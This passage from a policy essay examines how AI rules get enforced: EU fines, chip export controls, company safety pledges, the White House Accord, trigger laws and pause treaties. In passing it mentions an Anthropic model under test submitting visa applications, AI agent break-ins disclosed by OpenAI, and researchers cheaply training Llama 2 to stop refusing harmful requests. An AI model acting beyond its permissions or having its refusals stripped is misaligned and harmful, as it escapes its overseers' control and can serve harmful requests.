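An order to stop takes away the gain from breaking a rule, so it can work even on a company that could easily pay a fine. Suppose the invented company makes a fifth of its sales in the EU. Withdrawing its models there would cost it €10 billion a year in sales, or about €27 million a day. After 55 days, the lost sales would exceed the maximum fine. The company would also have to stop the conduct during that time, not just set aside money for a fine.

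In December 2022 Ireland fined Meta €390 million for using people's data for targeted advertising without a valid legal basis, and told it to comply. In April 2023 Meta gave a new legal justification and continued the practice. Norway's regulator then imposed a temporary ban and referred the matter to the European Data Protection Board, which represents the national authorities. On October 27, 2023, the board ordered Ireland to ban the practice throughout the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

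Meta began asking users for consent in November and offered those who refused a paid version without advertisements. The ban was not the only cause, since Meta had announced in August that it planned to seek consent. The General Court of the European Union upheld the ban on December 9, 2026 (*Targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, 2026). By then users had had this choice for three years, but Ireland had still not collected the fine as of April, when it last updated its list.

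Courts can undo orders as well as fines. In the TikTok case, Ireland's High Court upheld the €530 million fine but told the regulator to reconsider its order to stop sending data to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*). The court objected to the procedure behind the order, according to The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026). TikTok therefore avoided, at least for a time, the measure that would have changed its business. A regulator that wants to act quickly should take care over procedure, because a successful appeal can delay enforcement by years.

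Under the AI Act, the Commission can request that a company withdraw a model. If the company ignores the request, the fine under Article 101 has the same 3% ceiling, so a determined company could treat it as another possible cost. The article also mentions periodic penalty payments, which add up until a company complies, but sets no rate for them. Norway fined Meta one million kroner (almost €90,000) a day, which was too little to stop a company of that size. A daily penalty linked to turnover would be a stronger deterrent.

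A company could also obey an order to take a model off sale but keep using it internally to build the next one. For automated AI research, an effective order would have to stop that internal use or cut off the computing power the model runs on.

### Clearview AI and companies with no local presence

Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs from websites and social media and built a tool that identifies people by their faces. It sells the tool mainly to police. European regulators found that it had no right to use Europeans' faces this way. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million in 2023 when it failed to comply. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in September 2024, bringing the total to almost €96 million.

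Clearview called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable. It said it had no place of business or customers in the EU, which would leave European regulators without sales to block or an office to raid. American courts traditionally refuse to collect another country's penalties. As Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825, "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another."

Britain fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal canceled the fine in 2023 because it thought the regulator lacked jurisdiction over a company serving foreign police, but a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. After three years, the tribunals had decided only whether British law applied, and the regulator could not yet try to collect the fine.

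The Dutch authority said it was considering whether Clearview's directors could be held personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. Executives who want to travel to Europe may take the risk of personal penalties more seriously than a fine their company can ignore.

American law had more effect. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union under an Illinois privacy law, Clearview agreed to stop giving most private businesses in the United States access to its database. In 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement that gave the people in its photographs a stake worth about $50 million in the company. These plaintiffs could reach Clearview because its assets and customers were in the United States.

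OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have European offices and many European customers, so they can't easily do what Clearview did. A Chinese developer may be able to. When Italy questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app soon disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. A regulator that cannot punish a foreign company may still get businesses that operate in its country to stop distributing the company's product, but this doesn't change how the company trains its models.

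### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The Commission could order the developer to stop offering the files and pressure websites that host them. But it could not find and delete every private copy, so using the AI Act's power to recall the model would have little effect.

In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Meta sent removal requests to websites, but copies kept circulating. People can also remove a model's safeguards after downloading it. The same year, Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 training the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 to stop refusing most harmful requests.

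Supporters of open weights reply that outsiders can study such models, small companies can build on them, and nobody can cut users off from them. They add that the largest models need expensive computers to run, so a government could still supervise the cloud companies that provide them. That partly answers the objection for the largest models, but the argument will weaken as hardware gets cheaper and methods improve.

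A regulator that acts late can still prevent further harm from a closed model by making the company switch it off. Once an open model's weights are published, however, fining the developer would leave the dangerous model available to everyone. To prevent that harm, a regulator would have to test the model before publication and be able to hold back the weights.

### Chip export controls

Computer chips look much easier to control than model weights. They are expensive physical objects that nobody can copy by downloading a file, and one American company, Nvidia, designs most of the best AI chips. Since October 2022, the United States has required a license to export the most advanced chips to China.

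Smugglers have moved large numbers of AI chips anyway. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand illegally reached China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. The range is wide because people outside the trade know little about it. Prosecutors have proved a smaller amount. In October 2025 a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

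The Justice Department announced that case on December 8, 2025, the same day President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China. So even when officials can catch people breaking a rule, another part of the government may decide it no longer wants the rule.

The controls still have some effect. A rule can slow a country down even when many people evade it. Smuggled chips cost more and come without the maker's normal support, and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

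### The Megaspeed inquiry

A much larger case involves Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore. It has reportedly acquired $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia hardware since 2023, including more than 136,000 graphics processors, the main chips used for AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*). If these were all H100s working together, they could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks.

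The Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024 after its own monitoring raised concerns, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. US authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that June (Evertiq, 2026, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*). But Bloomberg found that Megaspeed later imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*).

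In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation into possible export violations. Commerce had paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request. No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by November 11, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

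The claim that Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China therefore remains an allegation. The later imports show that Nvidia's decision did not cut off the supply. They do not show that anyone broke the law, since a buyer can get chips from other sellers. A Chinese company can also remotely use chips that stay in another country, and the current export rules may not forbid this.

The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports that the dispute has also exposed divisions within the Trump administration. Whatever investigators find, about two years passed between the first official concerns and public confirmation of the criminal case. Criminal cases need strong proof, so some of that time was unavoidable. To prevent diversion, a government would need to act earlier, for example by checking where chips are after delivery and refusing new shipments to a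 buyer that cannot account for the old ones.

### Whether companies would move abroad

Companies often warn that strict rules will drive them away. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. In 2024 Meta chose not to offer European users its new models that could handle images, blaming unpredictable regulation. So far, the leading labs have usually delayed or withheld particular products in Europe instead of leaving.

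A company that moved its headquarters would still be covered by the AI Act as long as it sold in the EU. To escape the Act, it would have to give up about 450 million potential users. The invented company would lose €10 billion in sales every year to avoid a fine of at most €1.5 billion. The law professor Anu Bradford calls the influence of this market the "Brussels effect", and argues that companies often adopt European rules worldwide because one standard is cheaper than several. They are less likely to do so when a rule makes a product much worse or slows them down in a race with competitors.

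Some AI companies move abroad. Manus, a Chinese start-up that builds AI agents, shifted its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. When Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry began examining whether the deal complied with Chinese export rules, so the move had not put Manus beyond its home government's reach. A frontier lab would find moving harder because it needs huge data centers, a lot of electricity and hundreds of specialists willing to emigrate. An American lab might also need export licenses for its chips.

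Relocation is a more serious problem for rules about research than for rules about products. A lab that had to limit automated research in California could move that work to another state or country and still sell the results in California. California could ban the sale of models whose developers had ignored the limits, wherever they did the research. But to enforce the ban, it would need evidence from inside a foreign lab, which it could not get without the company's consent or the other government's help.

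## What can bind AI companies until the law applies

Even on a fast timetable, most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply until June 2029, two and a half years after its sponsors published the text. Until a statute applies, governments depend mostly on soft law, meaning codes, standards and commitments that set expectations but that they cannot directly enforce. Companies can agree to soft law within days, but they may not keep to it once that becomes expensive.

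### Marchant's case for soft law

Gary Marchant, who described the widening gap between technology and law in 2011, thinks soft law is the best available response to it. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he argues that waiting for legislators is neither reasonable nor responsible. Fifteen years earlier he had heard people insist that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, and in 2021 the United States still had no law specifically about it. Soft law can also apply across borders, and it is easier to try out and abandon than binding law.

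Marchant does not rely on trust alone, because outsiders can punish those who ignore a standard. Top academic journals, for example, refuse to publish stem cell research that breaks agreed rules. Insurers can refuse to cover a company, and courts can hold it liable for ignoring principles that its industry has accepted.

Marchant and a colleague, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, collected 634 soft-law programs on AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for making sure promises were kept. Marchant also concedes that it is harder to get companies to follow guidelines that hurt their profits. This is a serious problem for frontier AI, where the most important safety measure may be to delay a valuable model. A lab that uses AI to automate its own research also doesn't need outside approval, unlike stem cell researchers, who need journals to publish their work.

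### Anthropic's promise to pause

The weakest kind of soft law is a safety policy that a company writes for itself and can rewrite whenever it likes. Amodei defends such policies as part of a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread because they attract staff. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says this almost always makes those companies more interested in the practice. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research center GovAI supports part of this argument by noting that company safety frameworks became a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

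Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level before its safeguards were ready. On February 24, 2026, it replaced the policy with a third version that omits this promise.

| | Old policy | New policy |
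|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Anthropic will "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Anthropic will delay if it has a significant lead over its rivals and cannot show that catastrophic risk is under control |
| A rival goes ahead without safeguards | At first, Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency; from October 2024, it could also lower its safeguards if a rival's model already posed a serious risk | Anthropic may go ahead too |
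| What the public can see | Capability levels and the safeguards each requires | A roadmap of safety goals, regular reports on risk, and outside review of some reports |

Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for the change. Soft law is supposed to protect people until there is a statute, but Anthropic gave the lack of regulation as a reason for weakening soft law.

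Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says people had wrongly come to see the old policy as an unbreakable promise to pause unilaterally, though he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. He also thinks some old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. One commenter replied that if the promise had always depended on what rivals did, Anthropic could have written that into the policy.

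The commenter is mostly right, although the October 2024 exception had already made the promise partly conditional. Anthropic kept the policy when the burden was moderate. In May 2025 it added the stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the next level. But it withdrew the most demanding promise after 29 months, without having paused under it. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people now consider every lab's safety commitments worthless.

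AI companies sometimes make sacrifices for safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has a long section on risk reports, which give outsiders more to examine. Anthropic says that in April it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors, request outside review of those reports and approve the reviewers. This autumn Anthropic also delayed its next large training run, though no policy required it to. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28. But a regulator can't rely on such choices, because a company is free to reverse them.

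California's SB 53 partly solves this by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. However, a developer can still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### The EU's Code of Practice

An industry code is harder to weaken than a company's own commitments because no single company can rewrite it. Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but the Code is stronger than most because signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that leaves the Code has to prove its compliance another way.

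Independent experts drafted the Code with comments from about 1,000 participants. They published it on July 10, 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline, so even a voluntary code can be late. Companies can also reject all or part of such a code before they have had to do anything to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, but Meta refused, saying the Code went far beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

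Signatories of the Code promised to write safety frameworks, assess serious risks before releasing a model, and report serious incidents. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. The break-ins by AI agents that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 were the first hard test of that promise. The EU apparently learned of them from OpenAI's blog, so the AI Office seems to have received no early warning under the Code. The companies may have thought the reporting duty did not cover models still in testing.

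The Code had been in use for a year by then. It had probably made OpenAI and Anthropic better prepared for the office's questions, but the documents they volunteered were inadequate, and the office could not demand more without the statute.

### What companies did with their 2023 promises

A promise to a government is more awkward to drop than a company's own policy, because the government can complain. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, including testing models before release, letting outsiders look for flaws and protecting model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined over the next year.

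In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The companies may have done more than these scores show, since they have good reasons not to describe their security in public. But a regulator can't rely much on a promise that nobody outside the company can check, even if the company is keeping it.

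The companies made more precise promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, including to publish safety frameworks and be open about how they applied them. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, and published the first safety document about it about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its promises. Google replied that it was keeping them, and faced no penalty. Publishing the document on time would have been far easier than delaying a model for months, so a company in a hurry can fail to keep even an easy promise.

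### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the latest American attempt to rely on promises instead of law. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner. President Trump signed the accord about a week later, on September 29, 2026, which shows that Marchant is right about speed.

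Six company leaders signed with Trump: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose AI company is part of SpaceX. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed.

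Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
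2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

The first layer is broader than most American law because it covers training, before a product exists. But Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what this layer covers.

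The original text had no dates. The White House published the deadlines below after a meeting on December 3 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
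| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

A company can meet all these deadlines without making a model safer. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, and the companies write their own minimum standards. For the last item, the White House says only that the companies "will aim" to meet the deadline, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Still, the deadlines are early enough to matter. If the auditors start in January and take as long as METR did at Anthropic, their first findings would arrive around the end of March, earlier than most forecast dates for fully automated AI research.

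The Accord contains no penalty for a company that breaks it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals watch each other closely, but they cannot see inside each other's labs, and each may prefer to break the Accord quietly itself rather than start a public fight.

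A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the Accord. In October its leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the leaders is building a system for labs to report incidents, but that the first official meeting discussed no new laws or rules. The task force has, however, ordered a study of AI risks from the president's science and technology council (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). David Sacks, who opposes a slowdown, co-chairs that council and sits on the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

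The administration could still punish a company in other ways, such as with the export controls it used against Anthropic in June. That threat might frighten a company into keeping the Accord, but officials could ignore a breach by a company they liked.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

A public promise may be enforceable if it misleads people. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, and Zweifel-Keegan argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that this power covers commitments like the Accord. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force, so he is well placed to hear about a breach. The agency opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR around the time of the signing. But Ferguson has been cautious about AI cases. In 2025, the FTC under him canceled an earlier order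 against the maker of an AI writing tool.

Since 1983, the FTC has treated a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. If a company falsely announces that it has hired an auditor, the FTC would mainly have to show that customers cared. A promise to hire one is also deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, but the FTC would need evidence of that intent, such as internal emails. If the company meant the promise and later openly changed its mind, there is probably no deception. Anthropic announced its February revision publicly, so the revision is unlikely to count as deceptive.

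Deception law therefore works better against lying about safety measures than against dropping them. It also works better on precise promises than on vague ones. Almost any system could count as "robust internal controls", but a court can determine whether a company hired an auditor by December 31. The new deadlines thus make the Accord somewhat easier to enforce.

FTC enforcement would be slow. In December 2009 Facebook made public some information that its users had chosen to keep private. The FTC's settlement became final in August 2012 and included no fine, because the agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It can obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company breaks it. In July 2019, almost ten years after the change, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking its order.

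Pushing consumer law too far is also politically risky. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes how the FTC proposed limits on advertising sugary food to children in 1978, and Congress responded by cutting back the agency's powers.

Other laws avoid some of these problems. SB 53's fines for false statements about catastrophic risk do not require proof that a consumer relied on the statements. Shareholders of Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company can sue if false statements about safety affect the share price. But companies can respond to any of these laws by promising less. Lawmakers can prevent that by requiring companies to disclose particular facts, though they would have to pass a statute to do so.

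### Contracts with governments

A government that buys AI can write safety terms into its contracts without waiting for a new law, and those terms bind a company as soon as it signs. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truthfulness and political neutrality. Agencies had until March 2026, less than eight months, to update their purchasing procedures. A future order could use the same method to require companies to undergo outside testing or report incidents promptly.

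Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly lies about meeting important contract terms can owe three times the government's loss. Employees who expose the lie can receive part of the money, which gives them a reason to come forward that most AI whistleblowers lack.

However, a company can avoid the terms by giving up the contract. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That is at most 0.4% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, far less than it might gain by being the first to automate its research. Terms about the product the government buys also may not cover other models the company uses internally.

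The buyer may not want more safety, either. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 began because the company would not drop terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Cloud companies and chip suppliers could put safety terms in their contracts with labs and cut off computing power or chips to labs that break them. But they earn more when labs grow faster, so they have little reason to do this.

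### Laws that wait for a trigger

A trigger law binds companies more firmly than any contract. The legislature passes it in advance, and its duties begin only when a stated event happens. In 2019 Missouri passed an abortion ban that would take effect if the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. When the Court did so on June 24, 2022, the state's attorney general certified the event within minutes and the ban applied that day. Utah had a similar law, but a judge blocked it three days later. The Supreme Court accepted the basic method in 1892, when it upheld tariffs that depended on the president finding a certain fact.

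A trigger law for AI would let legislators complete the slow stages of lawmaking before the danger is obvious. It could also be easier to pass. Someone who doubts that AI will soon automate research can vote for a limit that applies only if it does, because they would expect the limit to cost companies very little. The invented clause below shows how a trigger law could work.

| Part | Clause |
|---|---|
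| Condition | In any month, AI does at least 50% of a developer's AI research without a person checking the work first |
| Certification | Evaluators paid by the government check the developer's monthly figures within two months. The head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation then has one month to certify the result or publish reasons for refusing. If the head does neither, the evaluators' finding stands |
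| Order | Within seven days, a named employee must approve each large experiment in advance, and no new model may direct research until the evaluators have tested it |
| Duration | 90 days. The center can renew the order once, after a new measurement, and anything longer needs a vote in Congress |
| Court review | The developer can appeal at once to a federal appeals court, which must decide within 30 days. The order applies meanwhile unless the court suspends it |

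The court would ask whether the evaluators followed the method in the law and whether the evidence supports their result. It would not reconsider whether 50% was the right number, because Congress would already have decided that. The case would therefore be narrower than a challenge to the SAFE AI Act's emergency power, where the two sides would dispute whether an official was right to see an immediate danger. Judges could read the company's confidential data in private.

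### How a trigger can fail

A trigger can fire too late because measuring takes time. In the clause above, up to a month passes before the developer reports its figure, the evaluators take up to two months, and certification takes one more. The legislature should therefore set the trigger below the level it is worried about:

trigger level = dangerous level − monthly growth × months of delay

Suppose legislators want the order to apply before AI does 70% of the research, and the order takes four months to apply once the trigger is reached. Anthropic's own measure of the work Claude "led" rose by about four percentage points a month. At that rate, the trigger should be no higher than 70 − 4 × 4 = 54%, and 50% leaves a small margin. If growth doubled to eight points a month, the highest safe trigger would be 38%, and with a 50% trigger the order would not apply until AI was doing 82% of the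 research.

In the same figures, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026. At a rise of four points a month, the share would reach 50% in February 2027 and the order would follow around June, a month after Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher. The trigger would probably come later than that, because people still supervised the work that Claude led. A developer could also delay it by having staff approve the AI's work without reading it. To detect this, the evaluators would need to check how long each review took and how often reviewers rejected the work.

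A trigger can also fire by mistake. If each monthly measurement has a 5% chance of wrongly crossing the line, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95^12 = 46%

Requiring two independent measures to agree cuts the monthly chance of a false alarm to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, and the yearly chance to about 3%. But if each measure detects 90% of real crossings, both will detect only 81%. A legislature could let a single measure trigger a mild order, such as the one above, and require two before ordering anything as costly as stopping a training run.

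Officials could abuse the trigger to punish a company or protect one. They might choose a measurement that catches a company they dislike. Anthropic might fear this after a judge called the government's supply-chain label for the company retaliation. Publishing the method in advance and using it for every developer would make that harder. Officials might also protect a company by refusing to certify, so the clause makes the evaluators' finding take effect if the center does nothing. Even then, a president could decline to enforce the order, as Trump did with the TikTok law, which only the US attorney general could enforce. Congress could reduce that risk by letting state attorneys general ask a court to enforce a certified order.

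## What law a pause would need, and whether it could be enforced sooner

The invented trigger clause would impose a short, partial pause on one kind of research. A binding pause has to go through the same stages as any other law, although some could be shorter. This also applies to a full pause, which its advocates often present as a way around slow legislation.

### Voluntary, national and international pauses

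| | Voluntary pause | National ban | International agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone must define | The training or research that labs will stop | The same, precisely enough for a court | The same, in terms that rival governments can check |
| Who must agree | Every lab near the frontier | A legislature, and usually a president or governor | The United States and China first, then most other countries |
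| What someone must monitor | Whatever the labs let outsiders see | Labs and data centers in one country | Chips, data centers and researchers everywhere |
| Earliest likely start | Days after the labs agree | Weeks after a shock, otherwise a year or more | Years, unless a crisis speeds up the talks |

Labs could stop training within days, but agreeing to stop would take longer. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would back a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). Scientific American reports that Anthropic also wanted a credible way to show that the labs had slowed, and suggested treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. These conditions are reasonable for a company that fears losing its lead, but they make a voluntary pause almost as hard to arrange as a treaty.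 Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he didn't think Anthropic's call was genuine. The labs might also need legal protection, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce.

A national ban would bind companies that don't want to stop. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Such a ban needs a definition that inspectors can apply before anyone has built a superintelligence. A new department would also take time to set up. The Department of Homeland Security opened in March 2003, about nine months after President George W. Bush proposed it, even though it could take over the staff of 22 existing agencies.

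California is considering a narrower ban. A bill from State Senator Jerry McNerney would temporarily pause development of recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). The bill is apparently SB 11, which Mowshowitz describes as an "outright moratorium". KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that lawmakers introduced the moratorium on December 7 in a package that also covers human oversight and emergency shutdown plans.

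Proposals for a worldwide ban go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which used principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Arms control treaties are usually slow to negotiate. The missile treaty that Anthropic suggested as a model took six years of on-and-off talks, from 1981 to 1987. The START treaty of 1991, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, took nine years (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

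### How much time a ban could save

In the seven-stage example, an ordinary AI law had a lag of 42 months when the agency wrote its rules during the waiting period. Suppose a legislature instead bans all training above a fixed amount of computation. Companies need little time to prepare to stop, and the statute already contains the number, so waiting and rule-writing might take 3 months instead of 12. Checking for large training runs might also take less hiring (3 months instead of 6), less detective work (1 instead of 4) and a quicker order (1 instead of 2):

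lag = 6 + 12 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 26 months

On these invented numbers, a ban could be enforced 16 months sooner than a law about testing. All of that time is saved after the vote, because recognizing the risk and passing the law still take 18 months. A ban would probably face stronger opposition, and if it took 28 months to pass instead of 12, it could be enforced no sooner than the testing law.

The shorter delay matters most in a crisis. Suppose a frightening accident persuades a legislature to act within two months. A ban could then be enforced 10 months after the accident, but an ordinary safety law would take 26 months. If a second accident came a year after the first, only the ban would be enforceable by then. This is a good reason to draft a ban early, even for people who hope never to use it.

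### The argument that stopping is easier than regulating

Some advocates of a pause argue that stopping AI development is easier to enforce than making it safe. An inspector enforcing a ban mainly has to find out whether a company trained a model above the limit, while one enforcing a safety law has to judge whether the company took enough care. In September, for example, Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care, according to Stan.

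The problem is worse between rival countries. Because no set of tests can prove a model safe, the United States and China could each insist on tests that favored their own models. They could also disagree over every other standard that requires judgment, and a ban needs fewer standards.

Large training runs also need too many chips to hide easily. If a ban required dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke it would need years to rebuild, leaving time to negotiate. If an agreement instead let companies keep developing approved kinds of AI, a country could quit and start using its data centers for forbidden purposes within days.

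This argument is strong for large training runs and much weaker for research, which can be small-scale and look like ordinary computing. It also compares the two policies only after governments have adopted them, though getting governments to adopt a ban is probably the hardest part.

### What the draft treaty would forbid

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their treaty would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

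| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training an existing model further with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training with more than 10^22 FLOP but below those limits | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Needs no approval |
| Keeping computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site | Prohibited |
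| Research that advances toward superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify | Prohibited |

The treaty's main limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold, which would rule out repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number because nobody knows how much training is dangerous. They define superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could test for. So the treaty would presume that anyone who exceeded the limits without permission was trying to build one, and inspectors would have to prove only the breach.

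The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council, and each could verify compliance for itself. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips until the technology for checking their use remotely is ready. Member countries could impose sanctions on a violator and, if those failed, use other means to disrupt its project.

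Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will for any of this, and propose starting with measures that build confidence and openness. A modest first measure may already be under way, since Amodei reports that the White House has taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China.

The draft treaty has also become outdated quickly. In November 2025, its drafters thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They warned that once someone trained an AI that could automate much of AI research, governments would need more invasive controls, covering how people used existing models as well as the training of new ones. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads part of its research, so a treaty signed in 2027 would probably need stricter controls than the draft contains.

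### Research on a small scale

A limit on training doesn't stop researchers from finding better methods. Scher and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

The treaty would allow groups of up to 16 chips outside monitored sites. At the rate used earlier for an H100, 16 of them would take 18 days to do 10^22 calculations and about five years to do 10^24. After three more years of threefold yearly improvements, the same chips could produce a model equal to today's 10^24 model in about 67 days, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

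The treaty therefore bans some research, which Scher and colleagues say is normally a bad idea. This makes the rule much less clear, because a regulator can count calculations but has to judge whether a paper on training methods brings superintelligence closer or only helps a self-driving car recognize a bicycle. The approved list of methods helps with medium-sized training runs, but someone would have to keep deciding which methods belonged on it.

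Governments would enforce the research ban through intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, few enough to keep track of. This plan, and whistleblowing in general, becomes less effective as AI agents take over the experiments.

### Hidden chips and rival states

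About 1,000 H100s could do 10^24 calculations in a month. Smugglers have probably moved many times that number to China, so a treaty that missed even a very small share of the world's chips could leave enough for a secret project. The chips would need power and cooling, but 1,000 of them use only one or two megawatts, which an ordinary industrial building can supply.

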